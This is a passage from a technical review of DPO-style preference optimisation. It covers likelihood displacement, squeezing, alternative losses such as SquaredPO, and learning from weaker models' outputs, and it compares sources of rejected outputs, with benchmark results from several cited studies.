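The squeezing effect acts through the coefficients that the CHES score sets to one. Each coefficient is the inner product of two prediction errors, and each error is the actual next token minus the policy's distribution over next tokens. In the four-token example, where token 3 is preferred and token 4 is rejected, the coefficient between them is 0.44, which is positive only because both errors include the same heavily concentrated distribution. The preferred token's coefficient with itself is 1.36, so one downward push on the rejected token can't outweigh one upward push on the preferred token, as the earlier calculation showed.

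But four of them can, since four times 0.44 is 1.75. Suppose the rejected output contains four unlikely tokens in contexts that the network represents in the same way as the preferred token's context. One step that combines four pushes down on token 4 with one push up on token 3 lowers the probability of token 3 from 0.09 to 0.05 and raises that of token 1 from 0.70 to 0.89. In this calculation, squeezing does make the preferred output less likely, but it requires similar representations and a rejected output with more tokens to push down. That would fit the long rejected outputs in the high-scoring triplets.

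Each explanation covers something the other doesn't. Squeezing accounts for the growing concentration on the most likely tokens and the influence of a longer SFT stage, while the movement of hidden embeddings accounts for the "No" over "Never" result and differences between triplets in the same dataset. The embedding theory assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, describes the change only at a single instant, and doesn't establish in general which long outputs will gain probability. It mainly covers one triplet at a time, though Razin and colleagues show that, for single-token outputs, other triplets can add to the fall. Training on another triplet tends to lower the probability of the current preferred token if the other triplet's preferred token is more likely than its rejected token in the current context, even when the two triplets don't contradict each other.

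### Displacement with the policy's own outputs

The two explanations support different choices of rejected output. Squeezing is weaker when the rejected output is already likely, which is a reason to use the policy's own mistakes. The CHES score is a reason to avoid pairs that the policy represents similarly, and two samples from the same policy are usually more alike than outputs from two different models. Razin and colleagues found harmful displacement in a safety experiment where the model being trained had written both outputs.

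*3D-Properties* compares the possibilities directly. The name stands for three tendencies that the paper attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected outputs, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those outputs, and a dispersion of probability to outputs that appear nowhere in the data. The argument begins with how sensitive the loss is to each probability. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs,

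$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

As in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, a small change in the less likely output's probability has the larger effect on the loss, and this imbalance grows as the rejected output's probability approaches zero. According to the paper, training then concentrates on the rejected output and has less control over the preferred one. The formula is correct but overstates the imbalance, because training changes the scores of tokens, and the paper's own appendix shows that the loss gradients on those scores are of similar size for both outputs. The paper attributes the fall in the preferred output's probability to the many tokens and patterns the two outputs share. This explanation is close to Razin and colleagues' account.

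The paper illustrates these tendencies with a small network that has four inputs and ten possible outputs, two of which never appear in the data. An output counts as on-policy if it starts with a probability of 0.12 and as off-policy if it starts with 0.02. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the preferred outputs became more likely at first, then less likely, and probability moved to the two outputs outside the data. The decline was mildest when both outputs in each triplet were on-policy. Training repeatedly on the same few examples exaggerates the effect compared with ordinary DPO.

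The experiment with real models used mathematics problems and Baichuan2-33B. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst using the standard solution as a guide. The off-policy pairs used the standard solution as the preferred output and an output from a small Qwen model as the rejected one. Each model trained for one pass over the data, and GPT-4 then graded its solutions to new problems. The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after DPO.

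| Preferred output | Rejected output | Preferred, before and after | Rejected, before and after | Solutions with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | −0.360, −0.363 | −0.363, −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Standard solution | Policy | −1.431, −1.273 | −0.353, −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Policy | Qwen | −0.346, −0.344 | −1.120, −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Standard solution | Qwen | −1.284, −1.227 | −1.145, −1.223 | 46.6% |

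Before DPO, the model got full marks on 44.5% of the problems. On-policy triplets worked best, and the rejected outputs fell least with them, which *3D-Properties* takes as the reason for their success. But they were also the only triplets with which the preferred outputs became less likely. In the other three rows, the preferred outputs gained and the model improved less or not at all. The same was true of the smaller Baichuan2-13B, for which the share with full marks went from 32.2% to 37.1% with on-policy triplets and to between 26.8% and 32.9% with the others. (The smaller model trained on the larger one's solutions, which were about as likely under it as text of its own would be.)

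In this experiment, a fall in the preferred output's probability was a poor guide to harm. On the CHES account, we would expect a small fall when one model writes both outputs, because the outputs are alike and the updates that raise one and lower the other largely cancel. The lost probability probably went to other solutions of the same kind. The gains in the other rows don't contradict Ren and Sutherland, since the preferred outputs in their runs also rose before they fell, and one pass over the data may have been too short to reach the decline.

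The comparison is weaker evidence about where rejected outputs should come from. Replacing only the preferred output with a standard solution removed the advantage, even though the rejected output was still the policy's own. In that row and the next, an output's label can be inferred from who wrote it, so the model may have learned style rather than quality. That problem would also affect the last row, yet there the 33B model did second best and the 13B model did worst.

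### Keeping the preferred output up

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred output to the DPO loss. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, this adds a term to the rate of change of the preferred output's likelihood. The term is never negative, so it always works against displacement, though a small weight may not be enough to prevent it. *3D-Properties* reaches a similar conclusion from its own formula, in which the upward push on the preferred output no longer fades as the rejected output's probability approaches zero. The disadvantage, as noted earlier, is that the result is sensitive to the weight of the SFT loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the SFT loss also helped less than removing the triplets with high length-corrected CHES scores.

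Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on the rejected outputs as well as the preferred ones before DPO begins. If squeezing is worst when the rejected output is unlikely, making that output more likely first should weaken the effect. They tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 triplets from Anthropic-HH, and compared the resulting model's answers to 1,000 test questions with those of a model whose SFT used only the preferred outputs.

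| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on bad answers. After four passes, both judges rated it clearly better, although they disagreed about how much. The tracked outputs also lost probability more slowly, and the policy's predictions became less concentrated. This is the best evidence that squeezing does practical harm, because the DPO stage was identical for both models. But the new model had also trained on twice as many outputs during SFT, which might have helped it for other reasons. The comparison left out answers that had broken down into repetition, which were less common with the new method, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

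Other remedies limit how much the policy can reduce the loss by making the rejected output less likely. SLiC, which predates DPO, stops pushing the two outputs apart once the gap between their log-probabilities reaches a set size. IPO sets a target margin and penalises the policy for exceeding it. Flex-DPO, from *3D-Properties*, gives each output its own beta, with a lower one for the rejected output. DPO-Positive instead adds a term that raises the preferred output's probability only when it has fallen below its starting value.

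The gains in the mathematics experiment were small. On the main test set, 29.9% of answers got full marks with DPO, 30.1% with Flex-DPO, 30.0% with IPO and 29.3% with SLiC. With 2,000 problems, differences this small could easily be due to chance. For writing poems, the best beta for rejected outputs was about 0.08, with the beta for preferred outputs held at 0.1. Lowering it further made the poems worse, perhaps because training then became too much like SFT. A bounded loss does not prevent displacement either, since IPO and SLiC also reward the gap between the outputs. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiment with IPO and found much the same behaviour as with DPO.

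### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty from which DPO is derived. Let $t$ be an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler penalty is a weighted sum of $f(t) = t\log t$ over all possible outputs. Other functions $f$ give other penalties, and for suitable ones the derivation of DPO still works and produces the loss

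$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big),$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected outputs and $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. For $t\log t$ the derivative is $\log t + 1$, the ones cancel, and the result is ordinary DPO.

Exactly the same loss provably follows from a penalty that covers only the outputs in the dataset. Under that narrower penalty, the penalty on a dataset output is smallest when the ratio of its new probability to its original probability is at the lowest point of $f$, which for $t\log t$ is about 0.37. If some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy under the narrower penalty gives every dataset output, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability. Avoiding this requires an $f$ whose lowest point is at a ratio of 1 or more.

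The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is an output's probability divided by its probability at the start of training. This function is lowest at $t = 1$. Its derivative is $\log t / t$, so SquaredPO works like DPO with a separate beta for each output, equal to the usual beta divided by $t$. If a preferred output's probability halves, its beta doubles, and any further fall raises the loss more. A rejected output's beta also grows as its probability falls, so the loss soon becomes small. With beta at 0.01 and the preferred output unchanged, a fall of 5 in the rejected output's log-probability brings the SquaredPO loss from 0.69 to below 0.001, while the DPO loss is still 0.67 and training continues to widen the gap between the two outputs. Making the preferred output more likely reduces the SquaredPO loss only a little, because $\log t / t$ peaks when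 the output is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, and declines after that.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with those of the original model. They also tested χPO, an earlier loss of the same family whose function is lowest at a ratio of about 0.57.

| Loss | Ratio where $f$ is lowest | Win rate after 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
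|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The order after four passes matches the theory's prediction. Preferred outputs still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the losses tended not to continue. Of the preferred outputs that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In the analysis, a lowest point at 1 or above is necessary to rule out the fall, but it hasn't been proved sufficient.

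After one pass, where many developers stop, the choice of loss made little difference. DPO was slightly ahead on the summaries, within the margin of error, and the two losses were almost level on two general tests of instruction-following. The settings were standard for DPO, and SquaredPO might do better with settings chosen for it. SquaredPO's win rate of 51% after four passes means that it prevented the damage from long training but did not make the summaries noticeably better than the original model's.

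## Can a model improve from outputs worse than its own?

Many of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's outputs are weaker than the models developers now train on them. A strong policy has little to gain from imitating weaker models. But the DPO loss depends on the difference between two outputs, so the policy might learn what makes one weak answer better than another and apply that to its own, better answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, and its results are the strongest argument for using triplets written by other models.

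They first removed from UltraFeedback all outputs from models ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the preferred outputs or DPO on the triplets. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following.

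| Policy | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred outputs made both models worse, while DPO with the same preferred outputs made both slightly better. The 8B model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, so the 8.4-point difference between the two methods is more striking.

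The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two outputs in a triplet. The hypothesis is that in some natural triplets, the preferred output is no better than what the policy already writes, so SFT on it doesn't help, but preference optimisation still makes the policy better than that output. This isn't true of all triplets, and some with a clear difference in quality make the policy worse.

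### Three headings over two

Quality is hard to measure, so Geng and colleagues first counted the bold headings in each answer instead. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Method | Headings in the training outputs | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
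| DPO | 3 preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings made the model use fewer headings, but DPO training with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading ones made it use far more. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The increase therefore came from the difference between the paired answers, not from DPO training in general.

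At 81 headings, the model was turning almost every word into a heading. The triplets taught it to add headings but not when to stop. The same could happen with any feature that improves answers only up to a point, such as length or detail. Headings may be unusually easy to exaggerate, though, since SFT on answers with nine headings also led the model to produce more than nine.

A second experiment used real differences in quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers. The source-ratio formula predicts some benefit, because this training should raise the probability of outputs that the 8B model already writes more often than the 3B model does.

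The policy's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on the policy's own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The improvement is small, but no preferred output in the data was better than what the policy could already produce.

### A cheap match for Tülu 3

The larger test started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The Tülu 3 team had built the original preference data by collecting outputs from a pool of mostly strong models and having GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used one small model for all the preferred outputs and the next smaller model in the same family for all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge.

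| Triplets | Preferred source's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mixed pool | 63.0 |

The policy's average on these eleven benchmarks was 57.2 before DPO, so the best of the cheap datasets matched the original. GPT-4o rated the preferred outputs in that cheap dataset 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when using that model's own preference data.

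The small models' average scores don't show some of their strengths. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the policy scored 31.2%, so the policy's rise to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a better source. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives clearer evidence that a model can improve from weaker outputs. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% on it, and its outputs helped raise the policy from 76.0% to 79.8%.

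Geng and colleagues read a sample of response pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models and found no single difference that ran through all of them. Sometimes only the larger model was correct, and sometimes it gave more detail. On questions with short answers, it sometimes reasoned step by step where the smaller model gave only the answer. A stronger model can learn to reason step by step without learning any new facts, which may be one reason pairs from weaker models are enough to improve it.

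### How large a gap, and in what direction?

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by training the Tülu policy on outputs from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always preferring the larger model's output. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's outputs from 1 to 5. The policy's results improved as the difference between a pair's average scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

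The preferred output's quality also mattered, but mainly when it was low. Preferred outputs from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the policy, helped less than the gap alone would predict. Once the preferred source was about as good as the policy, a better one added little. DPO with preferred outputs from the 3B model beat SFT on outputs from the 72B model. That comparison somewhat favours DPO, because it uses DPO's best result across several rejected sources for each preferred source, and because the policy had already trained on strong demonstrations.

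Training made the policy worse when the chosen output came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected outputs both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both outputs are much better than the policy's own, since training then makes good behaviour less likely. This is plausible, but they don't settle what the quality gap between chosen and rejected outputs needs, besides size, for training to help.

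A larger model isn't better at everything. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 and the 1.5B model scored 71.1. After training to prefer the 3B model's outputs over the 1.5B model's, the policy's own score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the preferred outputs coming from the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks. This can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on that pair still lowered the score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

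### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a gap can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting. Each model answers yes-or-no questions and is represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space. The correct answers define an ideal direction, and a model is more accurate the smaller its angle to that direction. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker one. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the weaker teacher's.

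When the teachers agree on a question, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all questions, the update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference always points partly towards the ideal, however poor both teachers are, because $\alpha_c$ is larger than $\alpha_r$. But it also contains errors from both teachers. Training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

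where $e$ measures how far the errors in that difference line up with the student's own. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so $e$ is usually close to zero. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The proof guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. If all three models' errors are unrelated, this student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% by the formulas. Training beyond that point makes the student worse as it approaches the direction of the difference itself, which is only about 57% accurate. This resembles the runaway headings, where training also kept changing the policy after the change had stopped being useful.

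But if the teachers' errors lie in the same direction, most of them cancel in the difference, and the student can reach about 87%. That would be a reason to pair models from the same family, as in the Tülu experiments, although real language models are far more complicated.

### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* cites the delta learning work and gives a practical reason for pairing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B. Few open models show their reasoning, so there was no large pool of them to sample and judge in the style of UltraFeedback.

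The earlier comparison of DPO with SFT doesn't show that a model can learn from worse outputs, because the model that wrote the preferred responses was stronger than the 7B reasoning model being trained (averaging 83.2 against 70.3). DPO raised the 7B model's average to 72.9, while SFT lowered it to 64.5. The benefit from DPO lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or an AI judge. In single runs, the final average was 74.1 when DPO came before that stage and 71.9 when DPO was skipped.

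A separate comparison for the non-reasoning model covered a wider range of triplet sources. The developers first tried to update their older preference data with newer models and a better judge.

| Triplets for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 preference data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
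| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst output always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Using better models alone didn't raise the average score, probably because even the rejected outputs were now good. Making the rejected outputs worse added 2 points. Combining judged triplets with triplets based on model size worked best, but about two-thirds of the gain over the size-based triplets alone came from one reasoning test, BigBenchHard.

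Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 triplets, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The larger model's answers were often much longer, so for ordinary conversation the developers kept only triplets whose outputs differed by at most 100 tokens. In *Research in the Wild*, their slides about the project, Geng and Lambert (2026) list other problems, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also found that a worse SFT checkpoint could end up much better after DPO.

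Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3B model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Its training used triplets from the same two Qwen3 models for the reasoning mode and the Tülu 3 preference data for the other mode. Geng and Lambert say this converged on a similar setup.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with a variant of DPO that gives developers more control over how the model changes during training. The variant comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which also reports that models learn more from triplets whose outputs contrast clearly. Hugging Face found the variant more stable than DPO and saw improvements in mathematics, coding and conversation, but reports no comparison between different sources of rejected outputs. SmolLM3 is therefore evidence that developers find the recipe useful, but not that its choice of rejected outputs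 caused the gains.

### Is the preferred output more important than the gap?

Pan and colleagues conclude instead that the quality of the preferred output matters most. They started from the same Tülu SFT model and used a reward model to rank five outputs for each UltraFeedback prompt. When the best output was always preferred, changing the quality of the rejected one moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than 3 points, but when the worst output was always rejected, improving the preferred one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. The pattern was the same on Open Assistant, a smaller dataset, where scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when only the rejected output varied and from 15.2 to 20.9 when only the preferred output varied.

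In the second test, improving the preferred output also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues built datasets that vary quality and gap more independently. In the table, higher reward-model scores (those closer to zero) mean better outputs.

| Preferred outputs' average score | Gap to rejected outputs | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
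| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The results rise and fall with the quality of the preferred outputs, down to the lowest quality tested. When the preferred outputs stayed the same, a wider gap between them and the rejected outputs added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With gaps of about 3.5, better preferred outputs added 8.7 points.

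Pan and colleagues go further and say that the preferred output sets a ceiling on performance. The Tülu experiments contradict this. The policy trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's outputs over the 1.5B model's rose from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 17.8. The policy's final score nearly equals the best score in the quality tests, but the two studies used different numbers of prompts.

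Most of the remaining disagreement may come from what each study measured. The conclusions about quality rest mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while the delta learning study averages eleven benchmarks. In the Olmo 3 comparison, making the rejected outputs worse raised the nine-benchmark average by 2 points but barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score. In the UltraFeedback test, GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.4% as the preferred outputs improved. The preferred outputs' style and detail may affect a judge's comparison of open-ended answers more than they affect scores on tests with fixed answers.

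Both sets of results also fit a rule that the preferred output should be roughly as good as the policy's own and the rejected one clearly worse, with little benefit from widening the gap further. The gaps in the quality tests may already have been wide enough, which would explain why changing the rejected output made so little difference. We can't check this directly, because the studies scored outputs on different scales and the quality tests don't report scores for the policy's own answers. The rule also doesn't explain why AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising as the preferred outputs improved.

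### When the comparisons are unreliable

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* that a weak judge's comparisons mostly don't teach a stronger model, even if a gap between weak outputs can. They used a small model to generate demonstrations for a larger one, for example Gemma 2B for Mistral 7B, on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. They trained the larger model on these demonstrations with SFT, then used it to generate pairs of outputs for DPO. A judge built on the same small model selected the preferred output in each pair.

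After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its small teacher, though it also learned some of the teacher's errors. DPO then brought little or no further improvement and sometimes made the model worse. When a judge with access to the correct answers chose between the outputs instead, DPO improved the model. The policy wrote both outputs in each case, so the failure came from unreliable labels, not from using other models' text.

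Changing beta didn't solve the problem. A low beta worked best when the comparisons were reliable, because it let the model move far from its SFT starting point. When they were unreliable, a low beta led the model to overfit the judge's mistakes, and only a narrow range of higher values helped at all. A high beta also kept the model close to the errors it had learned during SFT.

Ye and colleagues propose iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to improve the SFT data instead. It splits the demonstrations in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new outputs for the half it wasn't trained on, and the judge compares these with the existing demonstrations. Each round replaces up to 15% of the demonstrations with outputs that the judge prefers, then trains a new model from scratch with SFT. This beat DPO in all four settings, even though the judge was just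 as unreliable. Replacing demonstrations without a judge made the results worse.

The method also beat DPO when people wrote demonstrations in one to two minutes and compared outputs in under a minute. DPO with a low beta improved quickly at first and then levelled off. This looked more like the results with reliable comparisons, which suggests people could still judge outputs for these everyday instructions well under time pressure.

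Some of the labels in delta learning were wrong too, but they did little harm. The labels assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and GPT-4o agreed only 80.5% of the time. Yet training on GPT-4o's own labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from model size alone. This may be because errors scattered at random mostly cancel. If 80% of labels are correct and 20% are randomly wrong, the average training signal still points in the right direction, at about 60% of its full strength, and more data makes it easier to distinguish from the noise.

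Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a judge always prefers the same faulty method of solving an equation, every triplet about that method pushes the policy towards it. The logistic regression proof requires the errors in the training signal to be mostly unrelated to the student's own. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the judge and the writer of the demonstrations started from the same small model, and the policy had just learned from those demonstrations. The judge may therefore have approved the mistakes that needed correcting. Ye and colleagues note that errors in this setting tend to be systematic, but they did not test whether the judge's errors matched the policy's.

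Judging is also harder when one model wrote both outputs, because they are likely to differ less than outputs from two models of different sizes. In delta learning, the two models differ in ability whether or not anyone can recognise the difference in a particular pair. But this gap is reliable only for qualities that improve with size, and the jailbreak results show that some don't.

A weak judge can still be useful if developers account for its uncertainty. In EPFL's *CW PO* (confidence-weighted preference optimisation), researchers fine-tuned a weak model on human-labelled triplets, then used it to label the rest. Using its confidence in each label substantially improved the training of a stronger model. This should help most when the judge has low confidence in the labels it gets wrong, and much less when it has high confidence in them.

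## Do the model's own mistakes make better rejected outputs?

One reason to prefer the policy's own mistakes as rejected outputs is that they are the bad outputs users would actually see. Another is that lowering the probability of an output causes less squeezing when that output is already likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an early experimental case for training on the policy's own outputs. They found that sampling from the current policy generally helped, especially when the reference model rarely produced the good outputs.

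### Good outputs that the model rarely writes

Their simplest task used outputs of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward for each token. In one version, the reference model rarely produced the best tokens, and in the other it already favoured them. The policy repeatedly sampled outputs and imitated the best ones. With the total number of samples fixed, small batches from a recent policy worked better than large batches that went stale during training. Staleness did much less harm when the reference model already favoured the best tokens.

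The same pattern appeared when they trained language models to write outputs of a certain length. Frequent sampling sped up training when the reward favoured very short outputs, but made little difference when it favoured the average length.

For example, suppose the reference model's outputs average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. The shorter of two samples averages about 172 words, so a policy that imitates the shorter output in each pair of a fixed dataset ends up near 172. If it then samples new pairs and imitates the shorter ones again, its average falls to about 144, and another round brings it to about 115, provided the spread stays the same. But if the ideal length were 200 words, the first dataset would already contain plenty of good outputs and new samples would add little.

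DPO can improve a model more than SFT on the preferred outputs from the same data. In the task that rewarded short outputs, DPO on fixed triplets clearly beat SFT, and DPO on fresh samples did better still. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the negative gradient and fresh sampling have separate benefits that add up. The negative gradient also helped with other models' outputs: when they trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the reward much more than SFT did.

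These experiments mostly compare new samples with old ones from much the same source, so they provide little evidence on whether a model's own mistakes make better rejected outputs than another model's. In one task that comes closer to this comparison, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the outputs in the data to much shorter lengths, so the triplets included short outputs that the reference model would rarely write. DPO on fresh samples still did best, but length is unusually easy for a reward model to judge.

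They also found that using a model's own outputs doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. When a small Pythia model trained on its own triplets, both the preferred and the rejected outputs became less likely. When the Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred outputs became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that outputs from different models are easier to push apart because they differ more in meaning. This agrees with the CHES account, although the two models also differed in size.

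### Three models, two rounds

Sun, Li and colleagues directly compared a policy's own outputs with those of other models. The off-policy triplets used UltraFeedback's outputs, and the on-policy triplets used two samples from the policy for each of the same inputs. One ranking model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. They trained each policy with two rounds of DPO, using every combination of the two kinds of triplet. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

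| Triplets | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models', then other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own outputs and 3.1 from other models'. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own outputs and 12.7 from other models'. Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own outputs and gained 0.2 from other models'. But after one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own outputs and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback outputs. The better source therefore depends on the policy and can change during training.

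Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages. At first, a policy has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely produces a good output, so it needs varied examples from other sources. Once its outputs are reasonably good, it benefits more from high-quality ones, which it can now generate itself. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

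They also propose a test for which stage a policy is in. The judge compares the policy's outputs with the dataset's outputs for the same inputs. If the policy's outputs win more than half the time, it is in the second stage. (The paper's formula reverses the score, but its results make sense only as described here.) Before training, Llama-3's outputs won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After the round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's won 66%.

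With two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source for 14 of 15 starting points. Nine of them are weak evidence, because the models involved never scored above 10% and the results from the two sources often differed by about a point or less. The test picked the wrong source for Zephyr after a round of training on its own outputs. Zephyr's outputs won 58% of the comparisons, but it then gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback and only 5.5 from its own outputs. The judge's bias toward longer answers may explain the error, since Zephyr's outputs won only 46% after a correction for length.

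The test measures only whose outputs are better, but another of their experiments counts against the simpler rule this suggests, which is to train on whichever source currently writes the better outputs. They had Llama-3 write triplets for Zephyr. These were higher in quality than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and just as off-policy for Zephyr.

| Triplets | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
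|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Zephyr gained no more from Llama-3's better outputs than from its own. Variety therefore seems to matter early on, as the two-stage account predicts, perhaps because two samples from one model tend to be alike, while two models' outputs often differ in ways that teach the policy something new. Length is one example. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before training and 1,903 after the round on UltraFeedback. A triplet whose outputs are both long or both short does little to train the policy to write longer answers.

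In the second round, training on Llama-3's triplets improved the model about two-thirds as much as training on Zephyr's own, so most of the advantage over UltraFeedback didn't require on-policy outputs. The remaining four points might be a benefit of using the policy's own outputs. But without the correction for length, the two models had almost the same win rate, 37.0% with Llama-3's triplets and 36.9% with Zephyr's own.

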